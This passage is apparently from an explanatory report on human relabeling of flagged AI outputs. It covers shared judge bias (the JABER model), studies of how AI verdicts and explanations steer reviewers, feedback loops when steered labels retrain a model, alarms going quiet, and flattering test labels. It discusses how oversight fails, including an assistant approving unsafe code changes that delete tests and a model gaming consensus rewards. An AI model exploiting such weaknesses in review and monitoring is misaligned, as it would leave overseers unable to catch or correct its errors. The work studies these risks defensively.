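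Suppose that unbiased judges support a right label 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. In JABER's equations, a judge's accuracy and the bias add up on a logarithmic scale, so a bias of a certain strength in favor of the label gives these rates of support:

| | No shared bias | Shared bias toward the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 70% | 93% |
| Label is wrong | 30% | 70% |

When judges are biased toward a wrong label, a system that ignores the bias treats each judgment as independent, with odds of 7 to 3 for the label if the judge supports it and 7 to 3 against if not. Typically, 14 out of 20 judges will support the label, and a system that began with even odds will end up 99.9% sure that the label is right. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever bias makes judges support a wrong label more than half the time, such a system's certainty in that label approaches 100%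 as judges are added.

JABER avoids this false certainty, but more inspections can't show it whether the label is right. A right label without bias and a wrong label with bias both get 70% support, so inspections can't change their relative probability. If the system starts out 80% sure of the label and thinks a shared bias is 70% likely, which may be reasonable for an input that an alarm has flagged, its confidence will settle at 63%. It falls even though most judges support the label, because the observed 70% support rules out a right label with bias in its favor, which would have had 93%.

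The two rates will rarely match exactly in practice. But when they are close, the information from each inspection grows only with the square of the difference between them, so telling the two explanations apart may take more judgments than anyone will pay for.

A new label can distinguish the tied explanations if its source has a different ratio of bias to accuracy from the original labeler's, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. The label will then favor the true explanation on average. If a more accurate labeler is also more biased in the same proportion, its label can't distinguish the explanations. A larger model from the same family, trained on the same approvals, could well be more accurate on ordinary changes and still have the same ratio on the flagged ones.

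Separate probabilities for the label and the bias wouldn't be enough to choose the next step, because the best choice also depends on how the two are related. Suppose the label is 50% likely to be right and the bias is 50% likely to be present. If the likely possibilities are a right label without bias and a wrong label with bias, inspections are useless and the system should get a new label. If they are a right label with bias and a wrong label without it, support will be either 93% or 30%, and a cheap inspection is the better choice.

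### How much JABER gains

The gains in simulations were modest. Yang and colleagues compared JABER with a version that keeps the two probabilities separate, using 25 combinations of bias strengths and a high penalty for wrong labels. JABER's expected total cost was 4.65% lower on average, with reductions ranging from 0.6% to 13.2%. Planning several steps ahead instead of one reduced cost by 10.05%, or by 3.40% when the penalty for wrong labels was lower.

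The difference in errors could be much larger. In one simulation with high penalties, JABER accepted a wrong label in 4.5% of cases, against 15.2% for a system that ignored shared bias. With lower penalties, it often accepted more wrong labels than its rivals because the penalties didn't justify checking them. The simulated judges followed the same kind of equations that JABER uses, but JABER still outperformed the version with separate probabilities when the researchers changed the equation behind the judgments.

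They also tested it with real AI judges on 40 factual claims from FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia. They gave 8 of the claims a wrong initial label. One model inspected the labels and another supplied new ones, and both received the same background text, which could be misleading. A third model, from a different developer, acted as arbiter and looked up the evidence without seeing that text.

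JABER and two variants got all 40 claims right. JABER cost 2.67% less than the variant with separate probabilities and 16.99% less than the one that looked only one step ahead. The system that ignored bias made one error. A fixed order of steps, chosen in advance using JABER's model, did exactly as well as JABER, so adapting the order to each case didn't help here.

One of the claims was that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937. The book was published that day, so the initial label, "refuted", was correct. But the background text gave the date as September 22, so the inspection contradicted the label, and the new label was wrong. JABER then rated the wrong label 76% likely to be right. It had also raised its estimate of the probability that the background text was influencing the judges, and it sent the claim to the arbiter, which restored the correct label. A company could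 handle flagged code changes the same way by keeping in reserve a judge that doesn't depend on the old approvals.

JABER's advantage depends on the penalties for wrong and missing labels. When the researchers lowered them in the FEVER test, JABER cost 19.33% more than the version with separate probabilities. Sometimes further inspection wastes money. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test of AI judges against human preferences, follow-up judgments supported wrong initial choices almost as often as right ones (68.5% versus 68.8%), which is very nearly the behavior of Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. One such supporting judgment would raise a reviewer's confidence from 80% to 80.1%.

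A bigger problem for flagged inputs is that JABER needs good estimates of its judges' accuracy and bias. For the FEVER test, the researchers made these estimates from 16 other claims with known answers. When the estimates are wrong, the system can make poor decisions. On a set of health questions, it estimated that new labels were 72.7% accurate and so left every question unresolved, although the labels were actually 80% accurate.

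Flagged inputs come without known answers, but the software company could produce some by having senior engineers read a random sample of flagged changes in full, without seeing the assistant's verdicts. The engineers could then count how often the assistant had called the safe changes safe and how often it had called the unsafe ones safe. Even a rough count would show whether those rates were closer to 90% and 20% or to 95% and 90%.

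## What explanations do to human judgments when the AI is wrong

An assistant's verdict may change a reviewer's label even when it is nearly worthless as evidence. *Steering* is the change in human labels caused by an assistant's verdict or explanation. Steering can help when the assistant is right and the reviewer is wrong. For relabeling, the important questions are how people respond when the assistant is wrong and whether an explanation helps them notice the error.

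### How an assistant can change a label

To measure steering, researchers need to know what people would have decided without help. One way is to record a first decision, show the AI's advice and then ask for a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls it over-reliance when people give up a correct first decision for wrong advice, and correct self-reliance when they keep that decision. If the first decision already matches the advice, researchers can't tell from the final one whether people relied on the advice.

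With circular assistance, such matches are common. In the software company example, the reviewer misreads 120 unsafe changes as safe, and the sibling also calls 108 of them safe. The sibling doesn't change those 108 labels, but it may keep the reviewer from reconsidering them.

An AI assistant can steer a reviewer in several ways, often at once. The reviewer may copy its verdict. The explanation can also direct the reviewer's attention. If it cites the test results, the reviewer may open the test report and never look at the test files. Or the reviewer may accept the assistant's description of the case, such as "this change updates some outdated tests", and reason correctly from it to the wrong label. The reviewer may also become more confident without becoming more accurate, and so never ask a colleague for a second opinion. Hiding the verdict would prevent copying, but the explanation could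 still have the other three effects.

### A model that explained its guesses to its teachers

The experiment closest to relabeling flagged inputs comes from *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020). It used active learning, a training method in which a model picks the cases it is least sure of and asks a person to label them.

Participants read a customer's census profile and judged whether the customer earned more than $80,000 a year. One group saw only the profile. A second group also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the profile, the prediction, and a bar chart of the features that had influenced the prediction most, such as occupation and marital status. The explanation came from the same model that the labels would correct. Each participant labeled 20 cases for an early model, which had started from two labeled examples, and 20 for a late model,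 which had nearly stopped improving. Both models retrained after every label.

| | Profile only | With prediction | With prediction and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model: agreement with it | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Early model: human accuracy | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Late model: agreement with it | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Late model: human accuracy | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |

Ghai and colleagues report no significant overall difference between the groups in agreement or accuracy. The models also improved by similar amounts whichever group had taught them. Agreement does rise from left to right at both stages, which looks like steering, but there were only 36 participants, 12 in each group.

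The statistically significant differences depended on participants' skill, which the researchers had measured with practice cases. Showing the model's reasons along with its prediction, rather than the prediction alone, made skilled participants more accurate and unskilled participants less accurate (p = 0.03). Unskilled participants also seemed more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong, though that result was borderline (p = 0.05). The groups were so small that the pattern justifies little more than further study. Attitudes may matter too, since in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) annotators who viewed AI more favorably corrected fewer of its errors.

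In their comments, participants who saw only the prediction wrote mostly about the customer's job. The chart led people to consider more features, and some objected to particular ones, as in "Too much weight put into being married". But only one participant suggested adding a feature that the chart didn't show. A chart like this may help reviewers notice that a model gives too much weight to something. It is less likely to help when the explanation omits the decisive fact, as it omits the deleted test in the software example.

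Participants could also rate the reasons, and they rated them higher when the prediction was right than when it was wrong. But Ghai and colleagues found no such difference among the predictions participants had agreed with, so when people accepted a wrong prediction, their ratings of its reasons did not help reveal the error.

### Clinicians and a biased model

A much larger trial, which ended in 2023, tested an AI with a systematic error. In the trial, 457 hospital clinicians across 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see AI predictions alone and the rest to see predictions with image-based explanations. The predictions came from a standard model for three patients and from a systematically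 biased one for three others.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. Explaining the biased predictions therefore appeared to improve accuracy by 2.3 points (calculated from unrounded figures). This difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

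The trial therefore gives no good evidence that explanations made the biased model more harmful. Most of the harm occurred when clinicians saw the prediction alone, which is consistent with their adopting the model's verdict. But the explanations didn't protect against model errors in the way regulators had hoped when recommending their use. Even at the favorable end of the interval, clinicians who saw explanations would have lost about four points.

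The bar chart and the medical images are *explanations of the model*, because they indicate what produced its output. The assistant in the software example gives an *explanation of the input*, which states what the case is and which label it deserves. Language models readily write explanations of the input, which may well be more persuasive because they read like a colleague's argument.

### Following right advice and wrong advice

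Explanations of the input can raise average accuracy without helping people catch errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Participants saw photographs and specifications, along with a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the listings. Some also saw a written explanation.

People followed correct AI advice 74.6% of the time with explanations, up from 69.9% without, and their overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a fairly good result for explanations, but the gain came from following the AI more often, and Mishra and colleagues caution against reading it as better judgment about when to do so.

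The researchers also tested what happens when people see two further verdicts from the same AI, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. They chose listings for which agreement between these two verdicts gave no information about whether the overall verdict was right, but people still treated agreement as confirmation. Those who saw the separate verdicts overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, down from 41.9%, and this time the drop was statistically significant. A company that shows its reviewers several outputs from sibling models may get the same effect, even if it never claims the outputs are independent.

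A more persuasive style doesn't seem to make matters much worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted a person's income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy was about the same in all groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The most extreme style worked less well, perhaps because it was unconvincing.

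In an exploratory analysis that separated right predictions from wrong ones, Marusich and colleagues found that a substantial part of the extra reliance was on the wrong ones. In the used-car study, the measurable increase was on right advice. Explanations didn't make people better at telling right advice from wrong advice in either study, even though participants in the prediction task learned after each case whether their answer was correct. Reviewers of flagged inputs usually don't get that feedback.

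In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) make the stronger claim that one-sided explanations produce false trust. They recruited high school graduates to judge AI answers, half of them wrong, to problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

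| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

These numbers support a weaker claim, that people often accept wrong answers after seeing an explanation. They accepted more than half of the wrong answers after reading the AI's full reasoning. But each group had 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% is about four judgments. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that measure the group without any explanation did worst (47.3%, against 43.9% for those who saw an argument for the answer).

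Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Confusing reasoning seems to have made them more skeptical, which helped because most of those answers were wrong. An assistant with a failed mapping may give no such warning, because an explanation like "The change is safe because all tests pass" is short, clear and relevant.

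The evidence of harm is stronger when the explanations are wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes two earlier experiments. In one, people classified birds with AI support, and deliberately incorrect or misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, especially among non-experts. In the other, people classified buildings by architectural style, and incorrect written explanations made them worse at the task both while they had the AI and afterward, when they worked alone.

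That lasting effect is probably the best sign that people adopt an assistant's way of describing a case, because copying verdicts can't explain mistakes they make when there are no verdicts to copy. A reviewer who reads a hundred explanations that equate "safe" with "all tests pass" might also start to judge changes that way without help. The comparison is imperfect because the bird explanations didn't match the pictures, while the assistant's statement about the tests is true. People may find a true but irrelevant reason harder to reject.

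### Confidence without accuracy

Reviewers' confidence matters because it affects which labels they recheck. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to label short news excerpts as left, center or right. Participants then saw a GPT model's label with either a one-sentence or a longer explanation, and could change their answer. The model matched the reference label, which reflects the publisher's political leaning, on only about 42% of excerpts like these.

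Participants' confidence rose whether or not the AI's label matched the reference. They had about three times the odds of switching to a different label when the explanation was longer. The explanations appear to have influenced participants' judgments, but no group saw the AI's label alone, so the label may account for some or all of the rise in confidence. Political leaning also has no clear right answer, but the result is still relevant to relabeling because many flagged inputs are borderline cases too.

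*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people lose unjustified confidence once they check the facts. Its two studies were on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. The questions were about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and few participants knew much about these subjects. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

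In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with a chatbot and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's initial answer. They showed some discernment, moving toward that answer less when it was wrong. The half who had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions where the AI was wrong, though not significantly better overall.

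The second study gave people far more opportunity to find errors. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. They gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using any other AI. After this research they were more confident in the AI's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. Someone who verifies four true statements in an argument may come to trust the whole argument, even though the fifth statement is false.

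That explanation is plausible, but the main experiment had no group that researched the questions without seeing the AI's answer first. Some web pages may also have been misleading. Ten other people worked without any AI and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment, while another two did worse than nearly everyone. With so few people, it's hard to say whether the AI's answers held the best researchers back.

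Half of the 106 participants also received a list of suggested research questions, written by GPT-4, for checking GPT-4's answer. This help was close to circular, because GPT-4's own suggestions guided the search for its errors. The suggestions didn't help. Participants who had them gave correct answers 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. They moved as far toward wrong answers as the others did, and less far toward right ones.

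Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the list may have diverted attention from better questions. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did significantly worse. Among the other 39, who had clearer instructions and a bonus for each correct answer, there was no difference. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues add that these null results apply to the simple methods they tested and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

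### Experts and planted errors

Experts who form an opinion first may be harder to steer. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. They knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 26 valid planted errors.

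The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones, so they were clearly better than chance at finding errors. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

The experts rarely adopted the errors they missed. They revised only 21% of their 312 ratings on the planted errors, and 17% of those revisions, about 11 ratings, moved toward the wrong score. They revised slightly fewer ratings, 17%, when the AI was right, which limited how much it could help them. Even so, on the scores that the researchers hadn't changed, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores, though a second look without AI might also have reduced it. The AI sometimes detected things that all 12 experts had missed, such as a biology video placing DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division.

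This is the most encouraging result of the group for a company that relabels flagged inputs. But Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that an expert could verify from the video alone. The software reviewer can find a deleted test by reading the change, but may need to know the surrounding code to find other failures.

### Why average benefits don't carry over to flagged inputs

Studies of AI assistance usually report how much it helps on average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes one example in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Accuracy with explanations was 88.5%, which was not significantly higher. A hospital could reasonably conclude from such results that its specialists should have the predictions, but not that the predictions would help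 on the scans that an alarm has flagged.

The reason is a selection effect. Suppose the software company's model judges 10,000 changes and gets 400 wrong, making it 96% accurate. A good alarm flags 600 changes, including 300 of the 400 errors, so the model is right on only half of the flagged changes. If the company uses the same model as its assistant, reviewers will consult it where it is least reliable, and the better the alarm is at finding errors, the less reliable the assistant will be on the changes they see.

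A separately trained assistant would be less affected, because the alarm selects for the failed model's errors, not the assistant's. In the company's other numerical example, the separate assistant is right on 860 of 1,000 flagged changes and the sibling on 610.

We can use the used-car study to estimate how this affects people's decisions, because Mishra and colleagues report how often each group followed right advice and overrode wrong advice. The table below shows estimates for different levels of AI accuracy, assuming those rates stay the same. The first row is the experiment itself.

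| Cases on which the AI is right | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and separate assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 25% | 50% | 48% | 46% |
| 10% | 46% | 43% | 40% |

(The entries are the share of decisions that people get right.)

The fullest display is best when the AI is usually right and worst when it is usually wrong, with the break-even point near 50% accuracy. The lower rows are less certain because the groups didn't differ significantly overall in how often they overrode wrong advice. It is therefore safer to say that the benefit disappears than that it turns into harm. The benefit came mainly from right advice, which is less common on flagged inputs.

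In the study by Palod and colleagues, half the AI's answers were wrong, and participants who saw only the answers still accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones. People might become more careful if they noticed that the AI was often wrong, but a reviewer may be even less suspicious than those participants if the assistant has been reliable on thousands of ordinary changes.

### Scattered errors and systematic ones

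Only the trial with clinicians tested an assistant that researchers had given a systematic bias. The beginner model of Ghai and colleagues probably made patterned mistakes too, since a badly chosen weight affects every profile, but the pattern changed as the model retrained. Dong and colleagues deliberately varied the direction of their planted errors, making some scores too generous and others too harsh. The studies of used cars, exam problems, persuasive explanations, news excerpts and online research relied on whatever mistakes the language models made. Most of the evidence is therefore about a different kind of error from the one a failed mapping produces.

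A systematic error could be easier to handle. A reviewer who learns that the assistant always ignores edited tests can disregard its verdicts on changes that edit tests. But the reviewer needs feedback to learn the pattern, and flagged inputs arrive without known answers. The clinicians saw only three cases with the biased model, so they had little chance to learn its pattern. A longer trial might have found a smaller loss.

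People can sometimes catch an AI's scattered errors by getting it to contradict itself, but this may not work on a systematic error. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations from their first study in which people gave the right answer although the AI's initial answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the AI had switched to the right answer. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions probably won't work on a model whose beliefs are wrong but consistent. An assistant with a failed mapping fits that description. It may keep answering that the change is safe because all tests pass, however the reviewer rephrases the question.

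## How wrong relabels return to the model

Developers retrain the model on the relabels and may also use them to refit the alarm and test the new version. In the software example, when a reviewer follows the assistant's advice and calls an unsafe change safe, that change becomes a training example labeled "safe". Developers who look at the label later usually can't tell whether the reviewer reached it alone.

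### A simple model of the loop

A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate what steering does to the next version of the model. It covers only the unsafe changes among the flagged inputs. Let *a* be the share of them that the assistant wrongly calls safe, *h* the share that reviewers would wrongly call safe on their own, and *w* the share of cases in which a reviewer adopts the assistant's verdict. The share of unsafe changes that get a wrong relabel is then

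*e* = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *h*.

In the earlier example, the sibling labeled 90% of unsafe changes safe, and the reviewer, working without help, labeled 30% safe. If the reviewer adopts the sibling's verdict half the time, *e* is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6. This is lower than the sibling's error rate of 0.9 but twice the reviewer's unaided rate of 0.3.

What the model learns from these labels depends on how it treats conflicting ones. Suppose it reproduces their frequencies, so that it calls 60% of unsafe changes safe, and the company then uses it as the next assistant. In the next round *e* falls to 0.45, then to 0.375, and so on toward 0.3. Each round multiplies the gap between *e* and *h* by *w*, so steering slows the repair but doesn't prevent it. The error comes within five percentage points of the reviewer's after one round without steering, four rounds if *w* is 0.5, and 24 if *w* is 0.9.

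Now suppose the model instead learns the most common label for changes of this kind. Since 60% of the relabels say "safe", it calls all of them safe. As the next assistant it has an *a* of 1, which makes *e* 0.65, and the error never goes away. This happens whenever *e* is above one half, or equivalently when

*w* > (0.5 − *h*) ÷ (*a* − *h*),

which is one third with these numbers. Near that threshold, a small difference in *w* has a large effect. At 0.30, 48% of the first relabels are wrong, so the model learns the right label and its advice then improves the reviewer's work, bringing the error down to 21%. At 0.35, 51% are wrong, the model learns the wrong label, and the error rises to about 55%. Getting out is also harder than staying out, because once *a* is 1, *w* has to fall below 29%.

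Above the threshold, adding reviewers makes their majority vote wrong more often. When five people vote on each unsafe change, their majority is wrong 16% of the time if they work alone, and 69% of the time if they all see the same assistant and each adopts its verdict half the time.

### Frequencies or majorities

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the two ways of learning with photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. If two-thirds of the photographs are labeled "nurse", a classifier that always picks the more likely label assigns "nurse" to all of them, and adding its output to the training data raises the share of "nurse" labels. A classifier that assigns "nurse" two-thirds of the time leaves that share unchanged.

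They also prove a limit on how much bias can build up. If a training run adds at most δ to the bias in its data, and each round brings *m* fresh human labels and *k* labels from the model, the total added bias is at most δ × (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*. This limit is 2δ if half the new labels are human and 10δ if a tenth are. The proof assumes that the fresh labels come from people the model hasn't influenced, so a company that counts steered relabels as human will underestimate how much bias can build up.

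Real networks can learn in either way, depending partly on the noise in the labels. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad. The researchers then trained a network on different sets of labels, all with the same slight bias toward "more sad".

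| Training labels | Labels that are correct | "More sad" among the labels | "More sad" from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 3% switched | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| People's answers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random labels | 50% | 53% | 100% |

With nearly clean labels the network reproduced the tilt, and with pure noise it gave the majority label every time. Reviewers are likely to disagree on flagged inputs because these are the unusual cases, so it is probably more realistic to assume that the model learns the majority label for them.

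Glickman and Sharot also measured something close to *w*. New participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of a network trained on people's judgments, and switched in 32.7% of the cases where the two differed. This rate matches the threshold almost exactly, but only by coincidence, since *a* and *h* are invented. The participants' own first answers also drifted, from 50% "more sad" before they saw the network's answers to 61% in the last block of trials. In the software example, such a drift would raise *h*, and a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 would lower the threshold for *w* from a third to a fifth.

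### Where the calculation can go wrong

The calculation assumes that reviewers adopt right and wrong verdicts equally often. If they adopt wrong verdicts less often, *e* will be lower, though most of the steering experiments give little reason to expect this. The calculation also assumes that the retrained model becomes the next assistant. If the company keeps the old assistant, *a* stays at 0.9 and *e* at 0.6, so even a model that learns frequencies stops improving after the first round.

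Another assumption is that the model can distinguish unsafe changes from safe ones that also edit tests. In the earlier example, 60% of the flagged changes were safe. If the model cannot distinguish the two kinds and learns the majority label, it will approve all the flagged changes, even if every relabel is right.

The threshold also understates the risk if the errors are unevenly spread. Suppose *w* is 0.25, so that only 45% of unsafe changes get a wrong relabel. If half of the unsafe changes openly delete tests and half disable them through a settings file, the error rate could be 20% for the deletions and 70% for the settings changes. A model that can tell the two apart will learn to reject the deletions and keep approving the settings changes that disable tests.

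Experiments with real data support this worry about errors that follow a pattern. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated two decades of yearly updates to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. In their worst case, every patient whom the model wrongly expected to die was recorded as a death in the next training set, as might happen if doctors stopped treatment on its advice. The model deteriorated, and when its error rate was high, larger networks deteriorated faster because they fitted the wrong labels better. Methods for finding mislabeled examples didn't help much. On credit data, none of the three methods found these errors better than chance.

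More encouragingly, correcting a random half of the model's errors slowed the decline more than moving its cutoff to halve the error rate, because the new cutoff removed only borderline errors. A reviewer who resists the assistant half the time may therefore do more good than the halved error rate alone would lead us to expect, provided the resistance is spread over all kinds of unsafe change. Adam and colleagues also found frequent updates less harmful when the original training data stayed in use. That helps little when a mapping has failed, because the old approvals are consistent with both the wrong rule and the right one.

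### Training on one's own labels

If reviewers adopt every verdict, *w* is 1 and the relabels are just the model's output. Researchers have long studied this case as self-training, in which a model labels new examples and then learns from those labels. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls a network's overfitting to its own wrong labels "confirmation bias", and reduces it partly by putting a minimum number of correctly labeled examples in every training batch. Even so, the gains from self-training often level off after a few rounds, as Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues describe in *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (2023).

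Some developers now train language models similarly, by rewarding the answer a model gives most often over several attempts at a problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, this drives the model toward whichever answer it already favored, right or wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme example in which a small model ended up answering 0 to different science problems, even though its written reasoning still contained the right answers. It earned full reward because all its attempts agreed.

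But this kind of training often works nearly as well as training on true answers. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) attribute this to the model learning from many problems at once. Correct answers push it in a common direction, while wrong majority answers tend to be specific to their problems and cancel out. Randomly flipping 30% of the correct rewards left the direction of the training update unchanged and, by their formula, should shrink the update to 40% of its size. When they flipped the same share by a single rule based on answer length, the update no longer pointed in that direction.

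This is a problem for relabeling because the errors of a failed mapping follow a single rule. A hundred wrong labels may do the model little harm if each reviewer misread a different change for a different reason, but they can teach it the failed rule again if all the reviewers accepted that passing tests make a change safe.

### When the alarm goes quiet

People see only the inputs the alarm flags, so the repair continues only as long as the alarm keeps flagging them. Suppose developers refit the alarm on the enlarged training data after each round. An alarm for unusual inputs at first flags changes that edit tests, because the training data contains none. Once the data contains hundreds, the alarm stops flagging such changes, whether their labels are right or wrong.

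Other kinds of alarm can fail in the same way. If the alarm measures the model's uncertainty, retraining on labels that mostly agree will make the model confident, and the alarm will stop firing. If it counts how often reviewers contradict the model, steering reduces the count. In the example, the model is wrong on 90% of unsafe changes. Reviewers working alone would contradict it on 66% of unsafe changes, but on only 33% if they adopt its verdict half the time.

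If the alarm stops after the first round, the repair ends early. For a model that learns frequencies, the error then stays at 0.6, when several rounds would have brought it down to 0.3.

An alarm can also stay silent because the repair worked. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) tested an alarm on a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. When the researchers left the calculator unchanged, the alarm went off during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they kept retraining it, its predictions stayed accurate as conditions changed. The adaptation was real because the calculator's predictions don't affect whether patients feel sick. Even in medicine, outcomes aren't always so independent of predictions. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that clinicians who trust an algorithm follow up more often on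 the patients it rates as high-risk, which changes the data available to judge it.

Confidence can be a poor warning sign even before retraining. In tests for *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a model gave 339 distinct answers to a set of math problems when it reasoned first and 522 when it didn't. Answers to which the model assigned a higher probability were more likely to be right without reasoning, but more likely to be wrong with it. A confidence-based alarm tuned in one mode would therefore be misleading in the other.

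The software company could keep a copy of its original alarm and never refit it. The copy would still flag every change that edits a test, including the innocent ones, so reviewers would have more work. But the company could send them only a sample of the flagged changes.

### Tests that flatter the model

Developers might still discover the problem by testing the retrained model, unless the test labels come from the same assisted reviewers. In the software example, the sibling is right on 610 of the 1,000 flagged changes. If the test labels come from reviewers who adopt its verdict half the time, the sibling will match about 80% of the labels and seem much more accurate than it is. If the same reviewers worked alone, it would match about 60%. That is close to its true accuracy partly by luck, since some of the reviewers' mistakes make the sibling look better and others make it look worse.

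This effect is older than language models. For *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), trained students marked the grammatical structure of 360 sentences by correcting either another student's analysis or the output of one of two parsers (programs that analyze grammar). The researchers then scored both parsers against each set of corrected labels.

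| What the students corrected | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another student's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| The Turbo parser's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| The RBG parser's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Each parser did best on labels that began as its own output, although the two did equally well on labels people made. Each also gained two to three points from labels based on the other's output. The parsers had learned from the same data, which makes them siblings in the sense used here. Testing a sibling of the assistant would therefore not have removed the bias.

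Independent judges who didn't know where the labels came from usually preferred the ones people had made. They did so about 80% of the time when a student had approved an analysis of sentence structure that only one parser gave, but split almost evenly when both parsers gave the same analysis. Parsers that agree are therefore not always both wrong, and some of their gains from each other's labels may have been legitimate.

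*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect with language models in a larger, preregistered experiment. The 410 participants produced more than 7,000 annotations of quotes from community conversations. In the main part, annotators chose among 20 themes for each of 200 quotes about health and vaccines. Some worked alone, and others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested. A theme counted for a quote only if at least three of five annotators chose it.

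Annotators who worked alone chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested, and those who saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were displayed. The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of labels. For the same answers, it scored 0.47 out of 1 on the unassisted labels and 0.79 on the assisted ones. The open model Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its own suggestions. Assisted annotators felt more confident but weren't faster.

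The steering also changed what the data seemed to show. The theme "Basing decisions on data" applied to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them. On "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Schroeder and colleagues suggest something very close to circular assistance: the model may have had a different concept of such themes from the annotators, whose labels then moved toward the model's concept.

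The trial doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. Themes are a matter of interpretation, and GPT-4 may have pointed out some that annotators had overlooked. The annotators were also paid online workers, and specialists might have resisted more. But a company that saw only the 0.79 could not have known how much of it came from the model's influence.

### When the assistant earns a reward for acceptance

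In the calculation, *w* is a fixed property of the reviewers, but a company can raise it unintentionally by training the assistant on feedback about which explanations reviewers accept. This training is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

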